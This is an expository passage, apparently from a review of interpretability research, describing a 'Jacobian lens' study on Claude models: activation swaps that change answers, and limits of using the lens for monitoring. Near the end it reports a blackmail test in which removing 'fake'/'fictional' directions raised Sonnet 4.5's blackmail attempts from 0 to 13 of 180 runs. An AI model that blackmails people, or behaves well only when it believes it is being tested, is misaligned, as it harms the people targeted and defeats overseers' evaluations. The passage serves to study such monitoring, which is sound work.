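A researcher can also start from the network instead of from a proposed variable. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they compute the average effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer:

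$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts and every pair of tokens t and t′ in which t′ is either t itself or a later token. Multiplying this average by the weights that convert the final layer into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

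The table gives the results of larger experiments. All are for Sonnet 4.5 unless it names other models.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | Predicted answer ranked top in 70% of trials (Opus 4.5: 70%, Haiku 4.5: 54%) |
| Swap one concept for another, such as France for China, in 16 types of question | 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
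| Swap only the part of a concept's representation that lies along a few lens directions | 61% of answers changed as predicted |
| Swap only the rest of the representation | 28%, or 6% with the concept's lens directions held fixed |

In the last two rows, the lens directions accounted for only 10–15% of the variance in each concept's representation but produced most of the effect. The researchers also checked whether the "spider" direction partly encoded the answer "8". Swapping the animal worked in earlier layers than swapping the number did, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the answer.

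Unlike a flexible alignment map, the lens isn't trained on the results of swaps, so it can't learn to produce them. The lens suggested the animal as a variable, but the researchers still needed a small high-level causal model to test it. In that model, the animal determines the number of legs, so "ant" should lead to 6.

In another experiment relevant to monitoring, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions while it processed the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so information about the language was also available through a route that the swap didn't affect. A variable for harm might likewise control what a model reports about an action without controlling whether it performs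 the action.

The lens can still reveal things that a model doesn't report. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Removing the directions for these words, along with related directions, raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these directions.

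The lens also depends on existing vocabulary, a limitation that Hewitt and colleagues want to overcome. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept like those found in AlphaZero might not appear in any recognisable form. Some of its readouts made no sense to the researchers. It also lists words without binding them together, so it wouldn't show who had harmed whom.
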